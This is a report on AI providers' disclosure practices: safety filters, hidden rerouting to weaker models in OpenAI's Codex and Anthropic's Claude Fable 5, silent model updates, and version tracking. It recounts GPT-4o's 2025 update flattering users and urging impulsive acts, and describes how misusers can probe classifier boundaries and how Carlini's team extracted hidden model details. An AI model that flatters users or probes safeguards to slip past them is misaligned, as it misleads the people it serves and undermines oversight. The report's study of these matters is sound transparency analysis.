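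No company, not even IBM, published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those tests. Google's safety reason is a good one for withholding at least some of the prompts, because the ones that succeeded are working attacks. It is a weaker reason for keeping them from a trusted evaluator, since Google gives selected outside groups early access to its models and lets them turn the safety filters down or off. Google also publishes ShieldGemma, a family of filter models that reflects its general approach, but keeps the tests of Gemini's safeguards private.

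Describing how a company enforces its rules carries less risk. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it said that human reviewers and automated classifiers looked for misuse, and that repeated violations could lead to warnings, suspensions or bans. That information was useful to account holders and revealed no thresholds. Wan and colleagues found much less on enforcement in the system card for OpenAI's later o3 model.

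### Infrastructure and security

Some details of a provider's systems would help an intruder, such as the names of staff who can access the model's weights, the layout of the internal network, or an unfixed fault. Customers don't need these details, but they may need to know the class of region where the service processes their data, which company owns the servers, and what kind of protection the weights have.

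Sixteen companies promised the Biden administration that they would take certain security measures to protect model weights, but one study found that 11 of them had published nothing about this promise by the end of 2024. For the index, Wan and colleagues later asked what each company does to prevent theft of the weights, and eight of the 13 gave an adequate answer. An adequate answer can be quite general; the sample answer mentions encrypted storage, monitoring for suspicious requests and monthly checks on staff access.

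Wan and colleagues argue that a description at this level reduces security little, if at all. They note that Anthropic and Google both earned the point, even though they cite security when they withhold other facts. This is decent evidence that companies had been withholding more than they needed to, though it doesn't show that more detail would also be safe.

Customers have more reason to want to know a model's numerical precision. Providers can store a model's numbers with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run, which is called quantization, and this can change the model's answers. Google declined to give the precision of Gemini 2.5 Pro and offered no reason. The index's sample answer is that the company serves the model at 16-bit precision. That information seems unlikely to help an intruder, but it could help a developer investigate a sudden drop in quality.

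Google's reason for withholding energy and water figures concerns measurement rather than harm. Without a standard method, two companies' figures may not be comparable. Readers can still use a company's estimate if the company explains its method, and the researchers accepted estimates. IBM and Writer gave figures for both energy and water. Google gave only a total for all its data centres and offices, 6.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, so readers can't tell how much one model used.

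A better argument for withholding energy figures, though Google doesn't make it, is that they could reveal how much computation a company used in training. The index's sample answer estimates energy by multiplying computation by a conversion factor, so anyone who knew the energy and the factor could divide to find the computation. A company that has good reason to hide its training computation therefore also has some reason to be vague about its energy use.

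### Training methods and architecture

Google's argument about computation depends on combining facts. It holds that the number of arithmetic operations used in training, together with the model's size, its architecture and a summary of the data, would give competitors an idea of its approach. For ordinary text models, a common rule of thumb supports this:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

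A competitor who knows any two of a model's training compute, number of training tokens and number of parameters (for some designs, only the weights active at one time) can estimate the third. For example, 5 × 10²⁵ operations and 10 trillion tokens imply roughly 800 billion active parameters.

The researchers asked for training computation to one significant figure, so a company that reports 5 × 10²⁵ reveals the true amount to within about 10%. A tenfold band, such as "between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶", would reveal far less, but a regulator or researcher could still judge roughly how large the training run was. Outsiders may already know that much, because the research group Epoch publishes estimates for many models. Wan and colleagues used these estimates to show that the companies thought to use the most computation disclose the least about it.

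Google had already described the architecture of Gemini 2.5 Pro in general terms, as a sparse mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network processes each token. It withheld its own refinements to the design and earned no point, because the architecture question required enough detail for an outsider to build the whole model. Customers rarely need such full disclosure, and competitors would benefit greatly from it. A missing point on this question is therefore poor evidence that a company has hidden something its users need.

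IBM answered every question about what went into its model, so such disclosure is possible. But IBM had less to lose by publishing its methods than a company that has spent far more on a closed model. IBM says its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million, and it gives the weights away.

Some design facts are also harder to keep secret than companies expect. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2024) showed that the ordinary outputs of some commercial services revealed hidden details of the models' design, including the width of their internal layers. They warned the affected providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google restricted those outputs. The restrictions made sense but limited a feature that honest developers had used.

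### Distillation

Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without learning its design. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Developers commonly distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling someone else's model isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models.

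OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models, and in September 2026 the American government made similar accusations. The Chinese reply is that distillation is a standard technique.

Even if the accusations are entirely correct, they don't justify withholding the number of parameters or the cost of training. Distillation needs a model's answers, which the provider sells to its customers, so keeping those figures secret does nothing to stop it. Providers can defend themselves better through their terms of use and by monitoring for accounts that collect answers in bulk.

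A model's reasoning text contains worked examples that can be used to train another model, a practice called distillation. In the index's sample answer, a company withholds most of this text to prevent distillation but shows it to a few researchers under a confidentiality agreement. Wan and colleagues also accept a summary of the reasoning, which gives users some idea of how the model reached its answer. Google lets Gemini users choose to see the model's "thinking".

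The facts in a route receipt have much less value to a distiller. A fallback notice has some value, since it identifies answers from a weaker model, which a distiller might want to discard. But honest customers also need to know which answers came from a weaker model, and they presumably far outnumber distillers.

### Security by obscurity

Computer scientists argued about secrecy long before AI companies did, and *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) applies their experience to AI. Security by obscurity is the idea that hiding how a system works is enough to protect it. Auguste Kerckhoffs rejected this in 1883, when he wrote that a military communication system should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Modern encryption follows the same principle, so anyone can study the method and only the key is secret.

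The paper gives two main objections to relying on secrecy. Secrecy can make people feel safer than they are, and over time it tends to produce weaker systems, partly because outsiders can't find and report the faults. The paper concedes that hiding a system that is already well protected may make an attacker's work harder, and it doesn't ask companies to disclose every detail. For newly found faults, it describes a practice that many security researchers favour, in which the finder tells the company privately and publishes after a delay, much as Carlini and colleagues did.

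This argument holds well for the protection of model weights. If encryption and access controls are sound, a general description of them does little to help an intruder. The argument also holds, up to a point, for data poisoning. Google lists data checks and access controls among its defences, and these have to work even if an attacker correctly guesses the data sources.

This argument holds less well for safety filters. The owner of an encrypted file can change the key after a leak, but a classifier has no equivalent of a key. It makes statistical judgements, so it will be wrong about some requests, and its developer can't correct every error the way a programmer fixes a known bug. Kerckhoffs's standard would require a filter that still works against someone who fully understands it, and no provider has shown that it has one. Until one does, keeping the threshold secret is a reasonable extra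 layer of protection. The paper's argument is stronger against a provider that won't let any outsider test the filter.

Kerckhoffs's principle also has little bearing on commercial secrets. Google could publish the cost of Gemini without making the system less secure, but it would still have a competitive reason not to. In its answer on computation, Google cites trade secrets first and then security vulnerabilities that might follow from reverse engineering. The commercial reason is plausible for a precise figure. The security reason is much weaker, because knowing the number of arithmetic operations doesn't let anyone break into the system.

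Openness does not automatically improve security either. The paper cites security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws found. A provider that publishes hundreds of pages nobody reads may gain little, while a confidential review by a few capable testers could find serious faults. Under California's frontier AI law, which takes a middle course, companies publish safety documents but may redact them.

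For most of the facts a provider might withhold, there is a statement that avoids most of the harm and still answers the reader's question:

| Fact | Harm from disclosing it | Coarser statement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact filter threshold | Helps people get harmful requests answered | That a filter acted, the broad category and how to complain |
| Full tests of safeguards, with prompts | Gives out working attacks | Rates of missed and wrongly blocked requests; full tests for trusted evaluators |
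| Detailed list of training sources | Shows where planted data would count most | Shares by language and kind of source; a yes-or-no answer about a single work |
| Staff access, network layout and unfixed faults | Helps intruders | Types of protection; an account of each fault once fixed |
| Exact amount of training computation | Helps rivals estimate the model's size or data | A tenfold band |
| Complete architecture and training method | Saves rivals years of research | General type of model and stages of training |
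| Full reasoning text | Provides material for distillation | A summary, and whether the reasoning finished |
| Numerical precision of the model | Very little | None needed |
| Model version that answered, and any fallback | Little, beyond some help to distillers | None needed |

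## Two cases of requests sent to a weaker model

A provider reveals little by naming the model that answered a request, yet in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic gave some users weaker answers without telling them. In February, OpenAI sent certain requests to an older model, and users discovered this from their logs. In June, Anthropic introduced a safeguard that made some of a new model's answers less useful without changing the model's name, so users could not have detected the change from any log.

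### OpenAI's rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says this was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out.

Two automated systems monitored use of the model. A fast classifier picked out text about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then rated its risk. The risky categories included harmful actions, such as stealing passwords, and "high-risk dual use", which covers advanced techniques that both attackers and defenders need. OpenAI used the results to track each account over time and to route some high-risk traffic to less capable models. People who often used the riskier techniques had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber program.

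A careful reader of the system card could therefore have known that rerouting was possible. OpenAI's same-day announcement for security professionals, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), warned that the company's monitors might affect legitimate security work, but it didn't mention that a different model might answer.

On February 12, a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed that it had become much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in the model field of a response. In the resulting Hacker News discussion, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a commenter later complained that the rerouting had returned even though they had verified their identity. According to users at the time, a bug had made OpenAI flag some people by mistake, and the company appeared to have fixed it.

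OpenAI said it would add notices about the rerouting to all its Codex products, with a link to the verification page. A contributor to *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quoted this statement and the rule for developers who use the model through the API (the interface that lets software send requests directly). Under that rule, OpenAI might temporarily revoke developers' access to the model and return the error code `cyber_policy` if their traffic looked suspicious enough. Developers could hardly miss this error, but Codex subscribers got an ordinary-looking answer from an older model.

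*Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, an independent guide by Vaughan (2026), reports that by April Codex showed a notice when it rerouted a request. Repeated flags could still lead OpenAI to reroute everything an account sent, until the user verified their identity or the restriction expired. A security researcher might then get the older model even for an unrelated task, such as fixing the layout of a web page.

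The model field was valuable in this case because slowness and a different "feel" are poor evidence that a model has changed. The field settled the matter, but only for people who knew how to turn on detailed logging. (A separate complaint, that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke California's frontier AI law, did not concern the rerouting.)

### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra filters and is open to the public, while Anthropic limited Mythos to approved organisations. In its launch post, Anthropic said classifiers would look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. The older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer those requests instead, and Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

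Anthropic described a fourth safeguard only in the 319-page system card, not in the post. Willison (2026) copied the passage before the company revised it. The safeguard applied to requests aimed at developing frontier (the most advanced) language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), software that spreads training across many machines, and the design of AI chips.

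Fable would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would limit how effective the answers were and wouldn't tell the user. The card listed three methods it might use:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that the service adds to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which is a cheap way to make a slightly different version of a model.

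Anthropic didn't specify which method it would use for which request, or what a weakened answer would look like. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes a further passage in which the company said it expected little change in the model's behaviour beyond the intended one, and that Claude would still respond helpfully. This was hardly reassuring for affected users, since a deliberately weakened answer that seems helpful is harder to recognise than a refusal.

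Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on a single organisation could still have been large. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been affected. If they sent ten times the average, the share would have been about 3%.

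The usual records would not have helped these organisations, because the model name would have been correct and there was no fallback to report. Even in Schmalbach's route receipt, only the field for safety interventions could have shown that something had happened. Anthropic's developer guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), listed three categories of blocked request on launch day: cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It had no category for frontier AI development.

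### The criticism and the reversal

Researchers found the passage within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported objections both from supporters of open AI models, who often criticise Anthropic, and from AI safety experts who usually agree with it. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called them "secret sabotage" and thought they strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

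Some of the critics objected to the restriction itself, whether or not users could see it. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, feared that the limits would hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect thought Anthropic was starting to pull up the ladder behind it, according to WinBuzzer. (WinBuzzer wrongly describes the hidden safeguard as a defence against distillation. Anthropic's filter for distillation was visible from the start.)

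On June 10, Anthropic apologised and announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which had let the company release Fable quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that a filter flags). Anthropic called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and wrote that users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them and why.

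Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 11, and the changelog records that flagged requests about frontier AI development now fall back to an Opus model. According to the revised card, Anthropic worries about speeding up AI development as a whole, and in particular about helping other developers build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. It is uncertain how severe these risks are. It added a filter because its terms of service alone would not stop the developers most willing to break them.

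The changelog records the reversal well, with a date and a list of the affected sections. However, Anthropic replaced most of the original description, apart from some material in the section on the model's welfare, so anyone who wants the exact wording that caused the dispute has to find an old copy of the card or a quotation like Willison's.

The reversal satisfied only one of the two groups of critics. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* treats the restriction as a legitimate choice for a company that doesn't want to help its rivals, but describes the concealment as a serious mistake that Anthropic fixed within 48 hours. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

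### Whether to tell users that a filter fired

The main argument for concealment is that people who mean harm also learn from a notice. If they know that a filter caught one request and let another through, they can compare the two and learn roughly where the filter's boundary is. They learn much less from a weakened answer with no notice, and they may waste time trying to use it.

Anthropic also argued that hiding a filter benefits honest users, because a hidden filter can be narrower and so affect fewer of them. When it made the safeguard visible, the company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, which is consistent with this argument. Some people with harmless questions about machine learning probably lost access to Fable's answers because of the change that critics had demanded.

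Still, concealment was poorly suited to this risk. Anthropic showed notices for cybersecurity and biology, where someone determined to misuse the model might be planning an attack or a weapon. It is hard to see why the developer of a rival model should have received less information. The other filters had been tested more, including for over 1,000 hours in a program that invited outsiders to break them, but that would be a reason to delay the new filter or to begin with a broad one, as Anthropic did for biology, rather than to conceal its use.

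Anthropic had also announced the hidden safeguard publicly, in the system card. A competing laboratory would have known to be suspicious, and could have run the code it received or compared it with another model's. The people most likely to be fooled were those who hadn't read the system card or didn't realise their work resembled frontier AI development.

An honest user who sees a notice can try another model, rewrite a confusing question or complain. Without the notice, they might blame their prompt or, worse, trust the answer. Ball warned that hidden limits could damage research, including his own. A researcher testing Fable's ability to write training software might have published a low score without knowing that Anthropic had lowered it on purpose.

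Concealing a filter also makes its mistakes harder to find. People can't report a false positive if they don't know a filter acted, so a hidden filter may seem more accurate than it is. Anthropic's estimate of "very few" false positives may have been right, but it rested entirely on the company's own measurements.

As a compromise, a provider could log every hidden intervention for an outside auditor, who could then check the error rate without alerting misusers. This would be better than total secrecy, but the affected user would still be relying on an answer that the provider had made worse. The case for telling users is therefore much stronger when a provider alters an answer than when it only keeps the details of a refusal private.

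### One request and its record

In the Claude apps, when a request falls back to a weaker model, the user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. In the API, the service blocks the request and returns a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback.

An early version of Anthropic's documentation has sample responses for both situations. The sample request asks for `claude-fable-5`, limits the answer to 1,024 tokens and names `claude-opus-4-8` as the fallback. The response depends on whether the developer included that last instruction:

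| Field | Without a fallback | With a fallback to Opus 4.8 | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model` | `claude-fable-5` | `claude-opus-4-8` | The model that produced the response |
| `stop_reason` | `refusal` | `end_turn` | Why the output ended; `end_turn` means that the model finished normally |
| `category`, in `stop_details` | `cyber` | None | The broad policy area that the filter chose |
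| `explanation`, in `stop_details` | One sentence about possible cyber harm | None | The reason in plain language |
| `content` | Empty | A marker that names both models, then the answer | What the user can read, and where the switch happened |
| `usage` | 412 tokens in, 0 out | 412 tokens in, 264 out | The amount of text processed for this response |
| `iterations`, in `usage` | Not in the sample | Fable 5 with no output, then Opus 4.8 with 264 tokens | Every attempt, including the one that failed |

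The refusal in the second column is technically a successful response. A program that checks only for errors could miss it and show its user a blank answer, so developers also have to check `stop_reason`.

In the third column, the developer can see that Fable declined and Opus answered, but not which filter was triggered. When Anthropic reversed its policy, it promised to add the reason to automatic fallbacks within days, and by November 2026 the response usually included the category. Anthropic also added `frontier_llm` to the list of categories after the reversal. According to its description, harmless machine learning work can trigger this filter too.

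Only a safety classifier can trigger this kind of fallback. If Fable is overloaded or the customer has reached a rate limit, the API returns an error and does not try the second model. A developer who finds a fallback in an old log therefore knows that a safety classifier triggered it, even if the category is missing.

Refusals by a classifier and by the model itself produce the same `stop_reason`, but the category can also show which one refused. This doesn't always work, because Anthropic leaves the category empty when a refusal fits none of the named areas. The explanation can change without notice, so Anthropic advises developers to display it but not to build software that depends on its wording.

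These fields go to the developer, who decides what to show users. If the tenant's housing advice website runs on Fable, the site's developer may see that Opus wrote an answer and never tell the tenant. Anthropic guarantees a notice only in its own products.

### What stays private, and how users can object

Neither company publishes its filters' exact thresholds. OpenAI described its public account of the cybersecurity safeguards as a summary of an internal report and withheld further details, partly because they might help attackers. In *Cybersecurity checks*, its page for API customers, OpenAI says only that it may temporarily limit access to a model "if certain thresholds are met".

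Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's biology classifier is a smaller AI system trained on examples based on a written set of rules. The classifier deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic doesn't publish the rules or the size of this margin. The article therefore helps biologists understand why a harmless question might be sent to a weaker model without showing misusers how to word a harmful one.

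The record also doesn't identify the passage that set off the filter. This can be a problem for honest users, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* acknowledges that something the user never typed can cause a block. A user might rewrite a question several times without knowing that an attached document caused the block. Identifying the document, but not the exact words, would help and seems fairly low-risk.

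Users who think a filter has made a mistake can report it with a "Send feedback" button. Anthropic says it uses these reports to improve the filters, but it doesn't promise to review individual cases or reply. People who do defensive cybersecurity work can apply to a verification program that covers Anthropic's Opus models, and life scientists have a similar program. These programs help professionals who expect to be blocked often, but they are of little use to someone with one wrongly blocked question.

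OpenAI has a somewhat clearer procedure for repeated mistakes. It asks users to contact support with the exact message they saw, the model, the time, the request number if they have it and a short description of the task. Clicking the thumbs-down button also sends feedback, but doesn't immediately lift restrictions on an account. Most of what OpenAI asks for would be in a record of the request. Someone who received a weaker answer without being notified would have no message to quote and probably no reason to complain.

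### Published rates of fallback and error

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable's visible filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This fallback rate shows how often users could expect to get a weaker model, but not how many of those fallbacks were mistakes.

OpenAI published the recall and precision of the monitor it used with GPT-5.3-Codex. Recall is the share of risky items that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are actually risky.

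| Text checked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About 63% of the prompts and about 76% of the answers that the monitor flagged in this test were therefore less risky than it rated them. OpenAI had deliberately chosen difficult examples, including borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version, so these figures don't show how often the monitor was wrong in everyday use. They do reflect the company's stated choice to put catching dangerous activity first, even though this would sometimes block low-risk work.

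A customer couldn't use either company's figures to work out the chance that a particular fallback was a mistake. For that, a provider would need to have experts judge a random sample of real flagged requests and publish the share that were harmless, which wouldn't reveal any thresholds.

Anthropic's biology filter provides some indirect evidence. The company launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked to avoid delaying the model by weeks or months. In August it introduced a more precise classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic found that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. If the tests resembled normal use, most of the earlier biology fallbacks were for questions the company later let Fable answer, such as those from patients trying to understand their lab results.

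Those patients could at least see that a different model had answered. A visible filter also draws complaints and reports that help the provider improve it, although Anthropic credits the August update mainly to new rules, expert advice and retraining.

### Changes since June

OpenAI gave users more control in its GPT-5.6 models, starting in June. When a request to one of the stronger versions needs an extra safety check, Codex displays a message and may offer to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. The user can accept or wait for the check to finish. OpenAI states that Codex will not silently switch models through this control. It also tells users that the message doesn't by itself mean they broke a rule.

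Too many risky requests from one account can still lead OpenAI to temporarily run the extra checks on everything the user sends to the stronger GPT-5.6 models, including questions unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. The company tells users this can happen but doesn't say how many requests it takes.

When a request is blocked, Anthropic's apps switch models automatically, or pause the conversation if the user has turned off switching in the settings. After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. By October, biology requests fell back to the newer Opus 5, while offensive cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has also extended the notices and switches to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which have their own filters.

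One later change was worse for users. At first, Anthropic didn't charge for a request that a filter blocked before the model had written anything. It now charges for such requests if the filter concerned biology, distillation or frontier AI development, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic says it chose these categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but the help page doesn't give the rates. A customer whose harmless request is blocked may have to pay for it, and can't check how often such mistakes happen.

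Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on September 1, confirms that the model kept the additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. The October help page still listed a narrow set of frontier AI development tasks among the requests that visibly fall back to a weaker model. Fable 5.2, which followed in November, also has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology.

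## Unannounced changes to models in service

In both rerouting cases, some users received weaker answers than their chosen model would normally give. A service can also change for everyone at once while the model's name stays the same. Such a change is a silent update if the provider makes it without telling the public, giving the model a new version name, or repeating its safety tests.

A provider can change a service in three ways. It can train the model further, which changes the model's weights. It can change the components around the model, such as the system instructions, the safety classifiers or the documents the model searches. It can also change how its servers run the model, for example by storing the weights at lower precision or routing requests differently. Someone who notices that the answers are different usually can't tell which of these happened.

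### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear to the company by Sunday. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and started restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, ChatGPT had served the old version, the new version, the new version with a changed system prompt, and the old version again, all under the name "GPT-4o".

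OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update.

OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had too little information. It promised to tell people about future updates to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and to explain their known limitations. An announcement would have given worried users an explanation, though it wouldn't have made the model less sycophantic. The episode is a good argument against letting providers announce only the changes they consider important,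 since OpenAI misjudged this one.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published *Silent Updates*, which examines how much providers tell outsiders about changes like these. Their Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine companies that offer their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, which are services that run models, often another company's, for customers.

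One person scored the nine providers on 29 questions about version names, change logs, the retirement of old models, safety tests and similar matters, and scored the hosts on four separate questions. The scorer used public documents, terms of service and ordinary API responses. An independent audit then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. No second person scored the companies from scratch, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree.

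The providers scored 16.4 points out of 37 on average. They did best on naming their models and publishing safety results, and worst on connecting the two:

| Practice | Providers that follow it |
|---|---|
| Use versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keep public release notes or a change log | 8 of 9 |
| Publish safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Document a model name that will always mean the same version | 5 of 9 |
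| Publish a list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Name the exact snapshot tested in a safety report | 1 of 9, in part |
| Let outsiders connect a served answer to the safety test of that model | 0 of 9 |
| Name the dated snapshot behind their chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The paper is inconsistent about how many providers document changes in the behaviour of existing versions. Its text gives four of the nine, but the score printed beside that sentence is three. Both figures are a minority, so the conclusion holds, but anyone citing the number would need to check the scores for each provider in the accompanying spreadsheet.

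Customers who buy the same model from two companies may get different services. Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock platform listed it until September 10. Together AI and Groq both run the open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq doesn't publish the numerical precision it uses. Together was the only one of the seven hosts to do so, which shows that disclosure is commercially feasible.

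These scores measure disclosure, so they can't show how often providers make silent updates or whether any provider has served a different model from the one it tested. Some of Meta's API was closed to the public during the study, and Abraham and Bucknall marked what they couldn't see as unknown. The study is most useful as a list of missing records, some of which providers could easily supply.

### Aliases and snapshots in practice

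DeepSeek introduced the name `deepseek-chat` in May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall traced ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. A developer could have used a succession of different models in that time without changing a line of code.

In April 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that the model name would point to `deepseek-v4-flash` until July 24 and then stop working. A later version, V4-Flash-0731, had the same architecture and size as the preview but new post-training, the stage that shapes how a model responds. DeepSeek upgraded only the API, not the models in its app and website. A regulator who tested the app then would have learned little about the model developers were using through the API.

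DeepSeek did something similar with its larger model in August, when it moved V4-Pro from preview to general release and told developers that the model names would remain unchanged (DeepSeek, 2026). By November, DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) referred to a model called `deepseek-flash`, with no version number.

DeepSeek published these changes, but a developer had to read the notes and compare their dates with those in the application's own logs. A dated list showing which snapshot each alias pointed to would make this much easier.

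Aliases let customers receive corrections without changing their software, while a fixed snapshot keeps its faults until the customer moves to another version. But as *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* points out, an update that is an improvement overall can still make a customer's earlier test results useless.

Choosing a snapshot keeps the model the same, but the provider may still change a safety classifier or the servers. In 2025, for instance, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made answers worse without any change of model version. The proposed route receipt has a place for the version name and for safety interventions, but no standard field for the state of the servers.

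### The GPT-5 system card

A chain of custody is an unbroken record of what happened to an object, such as a blood sample on its way from a crime scene to a laboratory. Abraham and Bucknall apply the idea to AI services. An outsider should be able to trace the model name in an API response to the safety test of that exact version and the usage policy that applied to it. They found no provider where this was possible.

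A company can publish detailed safety results without identifying the model version they apply to. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 is about forty pages long and gives safety scores by category for several variants. It calls the tested systems `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offers dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Because the card doesn't connect those names, an auditor can't tell which snapshot produced the scores. OpenAI's usage policies apply to the whole service, so they don't help identify the version either.

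Anthropic came closest to publishing results that describe the model customers use. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can request by a fixed name. However, some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it means that some results do not describe the released model.

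OpenAI could have fixed much of this by printing the snapshot's name beside each table of results. An outsider would still have to trust that the named snapshot was the one running, but would know what the company was claiming.

### When a provider should have to announce a change

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) argues that telling users about every change would bury them in unimportant notices, while telling them nothing would leave them relying on habits they formed with an older version. People learn by experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. A doctor may have access to the update notes but no chance to read them during an emergency.

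The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment when the provider of a high-risk system makes a "substantial modification". This is roughly an unforeseen change that affects legal compliance, or any change to the system's purpose. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many smaller changes need no new assessment but still affect how people should use the system. They propose thresholds for deciding which changes to disclose to which users.

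Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for providers, each with its own consequence:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough change in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety questions, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable change in behaviour under the same name, such as answers following a required format less often | Update the documentation |
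| Component | A change to system instructions, classifiers, search systems, routing, tools, the computing budget for answers or the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

This is a clear improvement on asking whether a change is "material", because people can check whether a change crosses a threshold. The component trigger also covers changes that don't alter the model's weights, such as OpenAI's Sunday-night change to GPT-4o's instructions. However, the paper gives only illustrative thresholds, and somebody would still have to decide which behaviours matter and how much change is too much.

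Providers might also learn to keep scores steady on the official questions while behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing the questions regularly or letting approved outsiders use private ones, though they accept that this would only reduce the problem. Changes can also go undetected without any cheating. OpenAI's release tests of GPT-4o looked good because none of them measured sycophancy, and a drift test that measured only formatting would have missed it too.

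Several small updates could each stay below the threshold for notice and together make a large difference. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline, as well as with the previous version, would catch this. Requiring notice whenever a component changes would produce a long list of notices from a provider that adjusts its classifiers every few days. It would make more sense to log every such change for auditors and notify users only when the effect crosses a threshold. For a classifier, the notice could give the date of the update and the change in how often the classifier blocks requests.

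The triggers work best for hosted services. Once a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can alter the model without the original developer knowing, and the proposal doesn't settle who would have to report those changes.

### Checking the version with a hash

A content hash is a short code calculated from a file. Identical files give the same code, but changing even one number in a file will almost certainly produce a different one. Working backwards from the hash to a model's weights is practically impossible, so a provider could publish the hash of a secret model, and an inspector with access to the file could later confirm that it was the same one.

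Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each deployed version by a hash and keeps old versions available. This is the strongest version identifier that Abraham and Bucknall found. They argue that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the service is running an identical version.

A customer cannot use a hash supplied by the host to confirm which model is running, because the customer cannot calculate the hash from the files on the host's servers. A dishonest host could display the correct hash and run a different model. The hash is still valuable because it specifies exactly which model the host claims to be running, which a name such as "latest" does not.

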